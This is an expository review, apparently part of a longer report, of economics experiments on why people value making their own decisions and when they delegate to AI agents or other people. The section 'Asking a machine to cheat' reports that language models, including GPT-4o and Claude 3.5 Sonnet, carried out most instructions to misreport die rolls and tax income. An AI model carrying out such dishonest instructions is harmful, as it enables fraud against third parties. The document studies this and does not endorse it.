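Those figures come from the French and Japanese study, whose main purpose was to find out why people value decision rights. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish three motives. Independence is a dislike of being affected by another person's decision. Power is a desire to affect someone else's pay or to decide on that person's behalf. Self-reliance is a desire to see one's own decision carried out, whether or not anyone else is involved.

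They separated these motives by changing who the principal faced. Some principals played against a human agent, as in Zurich. Others played against a program that always picked the agent's version and drew its effort at random, with every level equally likely. A third group faced the same program, but it now acted for a person who earned the agent's points and had no say in anything. Principals knew how the program worked. The analysis covers 274 principals, 142 in France and 132 in Japan, and gives these average intrinsic values in points:

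| The principal faces | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A human agent | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program acting for a person | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

All three motives can be at work when the agent is human. When the program acts for a person, the principal still has power over that person's pay, but no human decision can affect her, so independence drops out. Only self-reliance remains when she faces the program alone. If the motives simply add up, subtraction gives the value of each one:

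independence = human agent − program acting for a person

power = program acting for a person − program alone

self-reliance = program alone

Self-reliance is the only motive with a statistically significant positive value in either country. In France, it comes to 36.5 points, compared with 5.9 for power and −1.1 for independence. In Japan, the figures are 40.9, −9.5 and −12.1. Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter, and the result also fits badly with Adam Smith's view that people love domination for its own sake.

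The finding is less precise than it sounds. The margins of error for France allow an independence value of about 12 points and a power value of about 18, half as large as the value of self-reliance. Self-reliance is also measured as the value that remains when no other people are in the game, so its estimate includes every error in the method. For example, if principals became more cautious when they priced lotteries, the bias would be about the same in all three groups. It would cancel out of the estimates for independence and power and remain entirely in the estimate for self-reliance.

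People might have disliked the program because it chose its effort at random. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with another 172 principals, some of whom faced a program that chose one effort, either 50 or 60, 95% of the time. If people kept decisions to avoid depending on chance, they should have valued control less when the program was predictable. Principals in Osaka did value it slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be accidental, and those in Rennes valued it somewhat more.

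Evidence from other experiments on the motives is mixed. Meemann also found that people valued a decision right mainly for self-determination, and that a dislike of interference by others mattered only when participants could lose money. Ferreira and colleagues report that Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) instead found independence to be the motive that mattered, with power again unimportant. Before making a choice, people in that experiment stated what they would pay to have it count. In the delegation game, a principal has already entered her version and effort, and delegation determines only whether they take effect. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that once people have made a decision, the wish to carry it out may crowd out the wish to be free of others.

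If they are right, a traveller who has already picked a flight may dislike having an agent book a different one more than a traveller who has not started looking would dislike having the agent choose. The delegation game measures something closer to the first case. It does not show what people would pay for the experience of choosing, because every principal has that experience anyway.

If people valued deciding mainly because they disliked interference by other people or enjoyed power over them, they would have much less reason to keep decisions from a machine. But participants in Japan valued deciding about twice as much against the program as against a person, and those in France valued it only slightly less against the program. A program that draws a number at random is very different from an agent that can compare hotels and explain its choice, but these results give no reason to expect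 people to stop valuing the decision itself when the delegate is not human.

### Decisions made by teams

Groups make many decisions about AI agents, as when a couple plans a holiday or managers choose software for a firm. In experiments, teams often come closer than individuals to maximising their earnings, so Buffat and colleagues expected teams to put a lower intrinsic value on decision rights. In Cologne, 30 pairs of students played the principal together. Each pair could exchange messages for as long as they liked but had to agree on every requirement, project and price. The pairs put an average intrinsic value of 17.6% on decision rights, almost the same as the 17.0% for individuals.

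Intrinsic value differed greatly between teams. At the end, each member reported whether she had felt excluded from the decisions and whether she had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both members answered no to both questions. These "smooth" teams had an average intrinsic value of 8.6%, and in four of the ten games their value was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other nine teams averaged 38.7%.

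The messages partly support the division. Members of the smooth teams made the same first proposal for the requirement 89% of the time, compared with 72% in the teams with conflict. They confirmed a proposal without discussing it 10% of the time, compared with 33% in the teams with conflict.

Talking a decision through may make people concentrate on the outcome, while friction may make them want to keep control. But nine teams is a very small sample, the questionnaire came after all the decisions, and the published abstract describes the analysis as exploratory. The comparison with individuals is also uneven, because it sets the teams that worked well against all individuals, including any who were confused or careless. Individuals selected for being clear-headed might also have had a low value.

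The high figure for the teams in conflict may not reflect a preference. The method assumes that the same person sets the requirement and later prices the lotteries. If one member gave way on the requirement and the other gave way on the prices, the gap between the two lotteries would partly measure the difference between two people. To test whether discussion lowers the value of deciding, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to discuss their choices and prevent the others from doing so.

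## Paying to choose between equally good lotteries

Principals in the delegation game had to set effort requirements and then price twenty lotteries, and the sessions in France and Japan averaged two and a half hours. Freundt and colleagues designed a simpler test that takes about 15 minutes online. Each participant first reveals which two lotteries she likes equally well, then says what she would pay, or would have to be paid, to choose between them herself.

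### Finding two equally good lotteries

One lottery is fixed and pays 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 points otherwise, an average of 1,350. The other is adjustable and has equal chances of paying 600 points or a larger prize, which the computer changes from one choice to the next. When the larger prize is 2,100 points, the adjustable lottery also pays 1,350 on average, so someone indifferent to risk would like both equally. A cautious participant might need a prize of 2,300 to like them equally, because the adjustable lottery is more likely to leave her with only 600.

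Each participant makes ten choices between the two lotteries. If she takes the fixed lottery when the prize is 2,200 and the adjustable one when it is 2,400, the computer offers a prize in between. It also sometimes returns to prizes at which her answer should be obvious. A participant who takes the adjustable lottery at 2,350 but turns it down at 2,500 has contradicted herself, and the computer lowers its estimate of her consistency. If she never contradicts herself, the computer can find, to within 10 points (less than a penny), the prize at which she is indifferent between the lotteries.

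### Putting a price on the choice

In the second part, the participant sees the fixed lottery next to the version of the adjustable lottery that she likes equally well. Either she or another participant will pick which of the two she plays. In ten further decisions, she can click "I choose" and pay a stated price, or click "I delegate" and pay nothing. Some prices are negative, which means she receives a bonus for choosing. If she would pay 150 points but not 160, choosing herself is worth about 155 points to her. If she turns down a bonus of 50 points, she gives up 50 points to have someone else choose.

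In the notation used earlier, the gain from keeping a choice is B + d, where B is the instrumental benefit and d the intrinsic value. Suppose each lottery is worth 1,300 points to the participant, and she thinks the delegate will pick the fixed one with probability q. Then

B = 1,300 − [q × 1,300 + (1 − q) × 1,300] = 0

whatever q is. She should therefore pay 100 points to choose only if d is greater than 100. It makes no difference whether she expects the delegate to be careless or to have odd tastes, and she cannot overrate her own skill at finding the better lottery, because neither is better.

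The same reasoning rules out ambiguity aversion, because even the worst lottery the delegate can pick is worth 1,300 points to her. Concern for the delegate shouldn't matter either, since he has already made his choices and receives a fixed payment whether or not she delegates.

### Who pays, and who pays to avoid choosing

Freundt and colleagues recruited participants in June 2021 and January 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 370 people whose choices had not revealed a point of indifference, which left 1,422. On average, these participants would pay 67 points to choose, or about 5p on a lottery worth roughly £1. That is 5.0% of the fixed lottery's expected value, well below the 16.7% from the Zurich delegation game.

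The average combines people with opposite preferences. The table also includes a laboratory replication and a version of the experiment in which the delegate is a coin toss.

| | Online, person as delegate | Laboratory, person as delegate | Online, coin as delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Average willingness to pay to choose | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |
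| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay to delegate | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Average payment to choose, among those who would pay | 184 points | 140 points | 152 points |
| Average payment to delegate, among those who would pay | 119 points | 89 points | 123 points |

In the main experiment, the people who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the expected value on average. The median across all participants was only 12 points, so a minority with a strong preference raises the average considerably. Thirty people accepted every price the computer offered. Excluding them and five people who delegated regardless of the bonus, the average falls to 58 points.

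More than a quarter of participants would pay to avoid choosing, and they gave up 9% of the expected value on average. The effort of choosing is unlikely to be the reason, because they could have clicked on either lottery at random and kept the money. Some may have wanted to avoid blaming themselves if the lottery turned out badly. Meemann could not detect people who would pay to avoid choosing, because participants in the Hamburg experiment could only offer to pay for the choice. A company that sells AI agents may have some customers who would pay to choose and others who would pay not to, and what attracts one group could put off the other.

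The percentages probably vary by country. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the preference in large general-population samples in nine countries and found that it was widespread but differed starkly between countries. The differences seem related to how far people accept hierarchy, and not to how individualistic they are, but nine countries are too few to establish this.

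The experiment also measures the value of choosing only among people who were asked whether they wanted to choose. Freundt and colleagues point out that someone who pays to keep a choice might have been happier if she had never been asked and another person had picked a lottery for her. Similarly, a traveller might pay for the right to approve a hotel when an agent offers it, but might not have missed that right if the agent had never mentioned it.

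### Whether the lotteries were really equal

If the computer's estimate of a participant's point of indifference was wrong, one lottery was slightly better for her, which gave her an instrumental reason to choose for herself. Suppose she is indifferent when the larger prize is 2,300 points, but the computer sets it at 2,325. The adjustable lottery then pays 12.5 points more on average than it would at her point of indifference. If the delegate is equally likely to pick either lottery, she gains about 6 points by choosing for herself. A typical error was 25 points, so such errors explain only a small part of the 67 points.

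Such errors matter even less for the 49% of participants whom Freundt and colleagues class as highly consistent. This group's likely error averaged 13 points, and the researchers estimate that the remaining instrumental benefit was worth less than 1% of the lottery. These participants would still pay an average of 76 points to choose, or 5.6% of the expected value. The instrumental benefit could have inflated the result substantially only among the most erratic 4%.

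Careless answers may explain some of the payments to delegate. Of the moderately consistent participants, 34% would pay to let a stranger decide, but so would about 22% of the highly consistent ones.

Participants' choices provide another check on whether they valued the two lotteries equally. Of the 743 who made the choice themselves, 49.3% took the fixed lottery and 50.7% the adjustable one. The split could also be even if half strongly preferred one lottery and half the other. But people with larger adjustable prizes did not pick that lottery more often, which they should have done if the computer had often set the prize too high.

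Meemann tested the effect of an instrumental benefit directly by including some rounds in which one lottery was better than the other. People offered an average of 5.1 points in these rounds and 5.5 in comparable rounds with equal lotteries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Small errors in finding the point of indifference are therefore unlikely to raise people's offers much. The result could also mean that people don't work out their offers very carefully, in which case the exact amounts are less reliable than the finding that many people will pay something.

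### Higher stakes and survey answers

People may be careless with a sum as small as five pence. The laboratory replication at the University of Fribourg used larger stakes, with each lottery worth about 6.75 Swiss francs. The students would pay an average of 43 points, or about 22 centimes, to choose, although the median was zero. This is more money than the online participants gave up but a smaller share of the lottery's value, at 3.2%. The difference between the two averages in points could be due to chance. The value of choosing therefore seems to grow with the stakes, though the experiment cannot establish whether it grows in proportion.

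Freundt and colleagues gave 791 of their participants five standard questionnaires about autonomy and control. Some measure how much control people believe they have over their lives, and one measures how much control they want. None of the scores was significantly related to willingness to pay to choose. A difference of one standard deviation in a questionnaire score went with a difference of at most 0.06 standard deviations in what people would pay, so these questionnaires would give a company little help in predicting demand without an experiment.

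The researchers attribute this to the difference between perceiving control and valuing it, but that explanation does not fit the questionnaire about wanting control. They also mention the more general problem that people's descriptions of themselves often predict their paid choices poorly.

Other survey questions may better predict what people will pay to choose. Freundt and Herz found that people who value self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing. In Meemann's much smaller sample, people who believed they controlled their own lives offered more for the right to decide. These links are too uncertain to predict what someone would pay for control from a survey answer about how important it is to them.

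Men would pay more than women on average, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks would pay more than cautious people. If participants had kept the choice because they saw delegation as a gamble, cautious participants should have paid more.

### Leaving the choice to a coin

In August 2023, Freundt and colleagues repeated the online experiment with a coin toss in place of the human delegate. The average willingness to pay fell from 67 points to 33. Among the 97 highly consistent participants, it was 15 points, not significantly different from zero, compared with 76 in the corresponding group with a human delegate.

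The careful choosers' average of 15 points does not prove that they are indifferent between choosing and tossing a coin. If their answers varied about as much as those of the whole coin group, a true average of nearly 50 points would also be compatible with the data. The two versions took place more than a year and a half apart, and Americans, who made up almost a quarter of the January 2022 participants, could not take part in the coin version. Since the preference differs so much between countries, some of the gap may reflect who took part.

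If the gap is real, about half of what people pay is for keeping the decision away from another person. The other half is harder to interpret, because someone who leaves a choice to a coin may not have given up any autonomy. Nobody else decides for her, and she knows the odds she is accepting, but she can no longer pick a particular lottery. Participants apparently disagreed about this, since nearly half would still pay to choose and almost a third would pay to have the coin decide.

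### Disliking randomness

People might also pay to choose because they dislike randomness, whoever is deciding. Suppose the participant's larger prize is 2,300 points. A coin toss between her two lotteries then amounts to a new gamble:

| Prize | Chance |
|---|---|
| 600 points | 37.5% |
| 1,600 points | 37.5% |
| 2,300 points | 25% |

The participant may like a random mixture of two equally good lotteries less than either one, even though the mixture is just as good in standard economic theory. She never compared this three-prize mixture with anything in the first part, so her answers there don't rule this out. If she does like it less, she would pay to choose in order to avoid it, and B would not really be zero. A human delegate could have the same effect, because she does not know which lottery he will pick.

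By the same logic, people who pay to delegate may like to randomize. Freundt and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which 29% of participants paid to have a random device choose between lotteries, close to the 27% and 31% who would pay to delegate here. The high share of moderately consistent participants who would pay to delegate also fits this explanation. Someone who likes to randomize will switch back and forth when two lotteries are nearly equal, which the computer would record as mild inconsistency. Paying for randomness is odd when people could produce it in their heads for free, but they may not be good at that.

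A dislike of randomness could account for the 33 points people would pay to avoid the coin, but not easily for the extra 34 they would pay to avoid a person. A fair coin is as random as a choice between two options can be, while a person may well favour one of them, so anyone who objected only to randomness should pay at least as much to avoid the coin. In the French and Japanese delegation game, Ferreira and colleagues found no significant evidence that people kept decisions to avoid depending on chance. Freundt and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot separate a dislike of randomness from a wish to decide.

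### From a coin to an AI agent

The coin result conflicts with Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that self-reliance alone explains the value of decision rights. People who care only about carrying out their own decisions should pay as much to avoid a coin as a person. Meemann's experiment, the closest in design to that of Freundt and colleagues, gives some support to each side. When participants could only gain, those willing to pay in at least one round offered an average of 6.5 points to stop a computer choosing at random and 5.9 to stop a person. When they could lose money, they offered 4.5 points to stop the computer and 5.9 to stop the person. These averages come from groups of just over 30 people.

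One possible explanation is that participants in the lottery experiment, unlike principals in the delegation game, had not yet made a decision that they might want carried out. Another is that the program in the delegation game may have seemed like an opponent because it always picked the project that was better for the other side, whereas a coin picks at random.

An AI agent can compare hotels and give reasons for preferring one, which a coin cannot do, but it is not a person. If people mainly object to having someone else's judgement replace their own, they may be as reluctant to delegate to an agent as to a stranger. If they object to being under another person's control, their reluctance may be closer to what they showed towards the coin.

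People may also value keeping a decision from an AI agent at less than 33 points or more than 67. Freundt and colleagues say that people could in principle be more averse to an automated draw, which they may think of as a machine, than to a human decision-maker. But a traveller who sees her agent as a tool that carries out her instructions may not feel that she has given up the choice, and would then pay less to keep it from the agent than from a coin.

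## Handing a decision to an AI or to another person

Participants in the shape experiment may have turned down good advisers because they distrusted algorithms or because they disliked handing the decision to anybody. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to offer a human delegate as well.

### The same people, two delegates

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, with money at stake, that separately measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. One experiment involved hiring, which calls for judgements about people, and the other involved forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants faced. Comparing the two measurements for the same person cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a high opinion of their own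 judgement.

Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that these agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If distrust of machines had been the main obstacle, they should have delegated more readily to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much algorithm aversion may be a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that efforts to increase the use of algorithms should address people's concerns about control as well as their trust.

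An earlier investment experiment, Germann and Merkle's *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023), fits this view. Young adults chose whether to tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They delegated the investing either way, so a wish to keep the decision could not affect their choice. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the manager and the algorithm.

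The Japanese results from the delegation game seem to conflict with this, because principals valued control about twice as much when the other player was a program as when it was a person. But that program chose its effort at random, whereas the AI agent in the hiring and forecasting experiments was good at the job. People may be more willing to delegate to a machine than to a person only when they think the machine is competent.

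### Overconfidence or a wish to decide

The comparison between two delegates does not show why people were reluctant to use either one. Suppose a correct forecast earns €10 and the delegate is right 70% of the time. For a participant who keeps the forecast, the instrumental benefit as she sees it is

B = €10 × (her estimate of her own chance of being right − 0.7)

If she is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time, B is €0.50 and she keeps the forecast even if d, the intrinsic value of deciding, is zero. If she knows her chance is 60%, B is −€1 and she keeps it only if d is more than €1. Overconfidence and valuing the decision itself both predict that she will turn down both the AI and the human. Telling her that the delegate performs better may not correct her overconfidence, because she can accept that it beats most participants and still think she is an exception.

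The experiments are therefore better evidence against a special distrust of AI than for a taste for autonomy. Asking participants to estimate their own chances, as in the quiz and shape experiments, helps separate that taste from overconfidence. Raising the prize would be less informative, because B grows with the prize and d seems to as well, judging by the Zurich results.

Another test is to show people their own mistakes, which should reduce overconfidence but leave d unchanged. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a hiring study of this kind by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler. Managers often failed to use a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their recruiting skill, and they delegated more after feedback on their errors. Explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics made no difference. Overconfidence is therefore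 an obstacle to delegation in hiring, one of the two tasks that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf studied.

Irlenbusch also reports that in an earlier experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback about performance increased reliance on an algorithm but rarely eliminated the desire for personal control. The desire that remains after feedback may overstate how much people value deciding for its own sake, since they can discount bad news about themselves. A company that sells AI agents might get an overconfident customer to delegate more by showing her own record next to the agent's, but this would not persuade a customer who simply likes to decide.

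People don't always hold back from delegating. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes lottery choices in which most people delegated from the start to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm that used their earlier choices to predict what they would have picked themselves. Participants know exactly what the first algorithm will do, so delegating to it is like adopting a simple rule, whereas they have to trust the second algorithm's guess about them. This could explain the result, which is otherwise surprising if people mainly want their own preferences to prevail.

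RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, an article from a German research centre, reports that experience also affects delegation. In a series of games about sharing and cooperation, participants were more likely to delegate to an AI again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. A fixed taste for deciding cannot explain these changes by itself, but people could still have one, since even someone with a large d will delegate once she learns that keeping the decision costs her more than d.

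### The risk of relying on a person

Experiments that predate today's AI agents found that people delegate more readily to machines than to other people. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found across three studies that people preferred to delegate to AI rather than to humans, especially when a decision could lead to losses. Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, let people delegate a search online and found that they generally delegated more to virtual assistants than to humans with identical characteristics.

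Candrian and Scherer connect their result to social risk, the risk that comes from depending on another person's decision. Suppose a friend and a booking program each have a 10% chance of making a mistake that would cost the traveller £50, an expected loss of £5. She might want £9 in compensation before relying on the friend but only £6 before relying on the program, because a friend's carelessness would hurt her more than a software fault. The extra £3 is a social risk premium. Such a premium would also help explain why, in the lottery experiment, people paid less to keep a choice for themselves when the alternative was a coin rather than a person.

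In Candrian and Scherer's third study, information about how the delegate reached its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This would make sense if people worry about a human delegate's motives and find an explanation reassuring. But the participants judged AI in 2022, before most people had used a system that could hold a conversation or spend their money. A modern agent may bring back some of the social risk if a traveller suspects it favours hotels that pay its maker a commission.

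### When a decision is a burden

The experiments so far mostly concern decisions about a person's own money. When a decision affects other people, the one who makes it may feel guilty or have to answer for the result. Delegating can relieve her of some of that responsibility, so her gain from keeping the decision becomes

B + d − r

where r is the value to her of the responsibility she would shed. Suppose B is zero, d is £3 and full relief from responsibility would be worth £5. If a delegate would take all the responsibility off her, she would pay up to £2 to hand over the decision. If she would still feel 80% responsible, r is only £1 and she would pay up to £2 to keep it.

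In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) used two online experiments with 5,639 participants to test whether people pass responsibility to an AI more readily than to a person. In the first, 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between two donations. A $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International would provide vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default, and anyone who kept the decision had 20 seconds to switch. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried out about one decision in ten.

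Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half could delegate it to another participant. The researchers would copy that other participant's behaviour, so delegating did not give anyone extra work. People who delegated never learned which donation resulted. In another version, participants decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy. A second experiment repeated the original choice with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, in samples representative of each population by age and gender. For some of them, the whole decision was hypothetical.

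| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Students, choosing a donation | 17.7% | 4.5% |
| Students, destroying a voucher | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| National samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| National samples, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People delegated more to the AI than to another person in every version, but most made the decision themselves whichever delegate they were offered. Unlike Candrian and Scherer, Hüholt and Szech found no sign that losses made the AI more attractive. In the national samples, 41.0% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy, so indifference to the donations probably does not explain most of the delegation.

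Comparing real with hypothetical donations is the best test of whether responsibility matters. When the donation was real, delegation rose by about 4 percentage points for the AI and fell by about 5 for a person. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another human, whereas an AI seems to be a different kind of procedure. But the AI was already 5 points more popular in the hypothetical version, where there was no real responsibility to escape, so responsibility can explain why the gap widened to 14 points with a real donation but not why it existed.

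The students' explanations also suggest that they thought the AI was better. Of the 68 who delegated to it, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision, while only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason. Wanting to hand over responsibility came up 13 times among those who chose the AI and 12 times among those who chose the person. Nobody had told participants how good the AI was. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated people like the human delegate.

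Hüholt and Szech argue that this faith in the AI was partly self-serving. Someone who wants to avoid a hard decision can tell herself that the AI will decide better, and not knowing how it works makes this easier to believe. People who could delegate to the AI rated its moral capabilities at 2.81 out of 5 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated the AI's moral capabilities at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so earlier opinions about AI should not explain the pattern.

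But the difference is small, and participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate. Some may have delegated for other reasons and then come to think more highly of the AI to justify their choice. Similarly, people who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI, but people who feel less responsible may also be more inclined to delegate.

Having to explain a decision can be a burden too. In the games described in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants had to write a justification for decisions they made themselves but not for those they left to an AI. They delegated at least 20% of decisions in every situation, though some may have done so only to avoid the writing.

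### Asking a machine to cheat

Responsibility can also affect what people ask a delegate to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave 597 Americans a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

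Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95% were honest. The others had to instruct a program to report for them, in one of three ways:

- People who wrote a rule for each possible roll had to state any lie explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a six after rolling a two. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- People who trained the program by choosing among three sets of example reports, one of them honest, could leave it to infer that it should cheat. About 50% chose the honest set.
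- People who set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", did not have to mention false reports at all. Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

The last figure depends partly on how Köbis and colleagues counted cheating. They classed someone who moved the dial one notch away from full accuracy as a partial cheat, although that person may have meant it as a harmless compromise. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

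This experiment shows that vague instructions make cheating easier, but not that people delegate in order to cheat. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so whichever method they had. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate with the examples and the dial than with the explicit rules, because those methods offered more cover for dishonesty. Those who chose to delegate were also about as honest as those who had been forced to in the first experiment. They should have been less honest if the program had attracted people who wanted to cheat. But participants could gain at most 25 cents from lying, so escaping responsibility may not have been worth much to anyone.

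Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. In the die task, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a task about declaring income for tax, they asked the AI to declare 82.9% of their earnings on average and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. Language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A dishonest principal therefore had an instrumental reason to prefer the machine, apart from any relief from guilt.

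After doing the task themselves and instructing both an AI and a human agent to do it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated also said this. They may value deciding for its own sake, but no money depended on their answer, and reporting ten die rolls is hardly more work than writing instructions for an agent.

### When people prefer a human

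Many studies find that people want humans to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray's experiments, cited by Hüholt and Szech, found widespread opposition to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the results were good. People in such studies usually judge a hypothetical case as observers. They have no hard decision of their own to escape, so r is zero.

People affected by a decision may object to a machine making it for a different reason. Hüholt and Szech describe Freisinger and Schneider's study of a fictional layoff decision. People deciding on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to an AI than people deciding for someone else, while those who might lose their jobs preferred a human. Irlenbusch cites similar evidence from recruitment, where candidates were less interested in public-sector positions after learning that an AI had identified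 them as suitable.

People affected by a decision do not always prefer that a human make it. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment about redistributing income, over 60% of participants wanted an algorithm to decide, although they viewed human decisions more favourably. Their preference may depend largely on which human they imagine. In a field experiment in technology recruitment described by Irlenbusch, telling candidates that an AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. These women may have expected a human recruiter to be biased. In the donation experiment, the human was a random participant with no special expertise, and people might have been less willing to choose the AI over an experienced charity worker.

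People's willingness to use an AI also depends on how personal the task is. In one study that Irlenbusch reviews, customers preferred a human at the start of a sale, when social contact was important, but an automated agent when they only had to enter their contact details. In another, listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned that AI had made it. People may therefore be more willing to let an agent book a flight than plan a honeymoon.

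Other people may also react badly when someone delegates a decision. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* describes a game in which lenders delegated more readily to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and least likely when the lender had delegated it to the algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have put in little effort.

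Finally, responsibility encourages delegation only if some of it passes to the delegate. Irlenbusch cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice than less experienced ones, because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. A travel agent who lets an AI book a client's honeymoon may still have to apologise if the hotel is still under construction, so her responsibility gives her a reason to make the booking herself.

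## Keeping part of the decision: advice, adjustment and override

The travel agent who worries about the honeymoon could hand an AI only part of the decision. She could let it pick the hotel but keep the right to change the room, or ask it for a proposal that she can turn down. Most of the experiments so far had participants either keep the whole decision or hand it all over. When people can keep part of it, many who would refuse to hand over the whole decision accept an algorithm.

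### A small right to adjust

The best-known evidence, from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), predates today's AI agents. Participants predicted how 20 real American students had ranked on a national maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's social position and the student's favourite subject. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 points on average. They earned more for more accurate forecasts.

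In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In an online experiment with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how far participants could adjust the forecasts. The table shows how many people chose to use the forecasts in these experiments and in two later ones.

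| Forecasts on offer | Largest adjustment | Chose them if fixed | Chose them if adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, test ranks (laboratory) | 10 points | 32% | 76% |
| Model, test ranks (online) | 10 points | 47% | 71% |
| Model, test ranks (online) | 5 points | 47% | 71% |
| Model, test ranks (online) | 2 points | 47% | 68% |
| Model, test ranks (later experiment) | 5 points | 46% | 69% |
| Another person, test ranks (later experiment) | 5 points | 21% | 41% |
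| Model, bike rentals (2025) | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

If people wanted to adjust the forecasts mainly to correct mistakes, they should have cared how far they could move them, but almost as many chose the forecasts with a two-point limit as with a ten-point limit. Moving every forecast two points in the right direction would have cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. The online bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 points of error, so that improvement would have earned a participant about an extra 4 cents. With about 200 people in each group, the true gap between the two limits could be as large as 12 percentage points, but that is still well below the 21 percentage points gained by allowing a two-point adjustment instead of none.

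On average, participants adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could move them by up to 10 points moved them by 5.0, and those limited to 2 points moved them by 1.3.

The right to adjust also made another person's forecasts more attractive, by 20 percentage points compared with 23 for the model's, so people seem to want a say whoever produces the forecast. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a small effect specific to algorithms. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose between a model and an equally accurate person. They picked the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the forecast unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. If people valued the right to adjust equally for both sources, that share should have stayed the same.

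### What the adjustments cost

People usually make a good model's forecasts worse when they change them. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 points, or adjust them freely. The group that could adjust freely earned an average bonus of 18 cents, compared with 19 cents for the group that couldn't adjust. Those who could adjust by up to 10 points did not earn detectably less than that group.

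In a second round, participants chose their own method. Those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 points on average, and those who adjusted it within the limit by 17.9, a difference well within chance. Free adjustment raised the error to 20.3 points and working alone raised it to 24.5. These people had selected their own methods, so the comparison is only approximate, but it allows a rough calculation of when a right to adjust pays for itself. Suppose that 47% of people accept a fixed model and 71% accept an adjustable one, as in the online experiment, and that everyone else works alone. The average error is then

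fixed model: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5

limited adjustment: 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 19.8

free adjustment: 0.71 × 20.3 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 21.5

Letting people make limited adjustments to a model's forecasts improves accuracy because more people use the model and they have little room to make its forecasts worse. When people can adjust freely, the harm from their changes cancels out the benefit of wider use. Free adjustment would do better if more people refused to use a model they couldn't adjust. This was the case in the laboratory, where participants who could adjust freely were more accurate than those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all.

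In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model in the first chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it as it was. This might mean that a little control makes people more willing to delegate fully later. But the difference might also arise because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how poor those forecasts would be.

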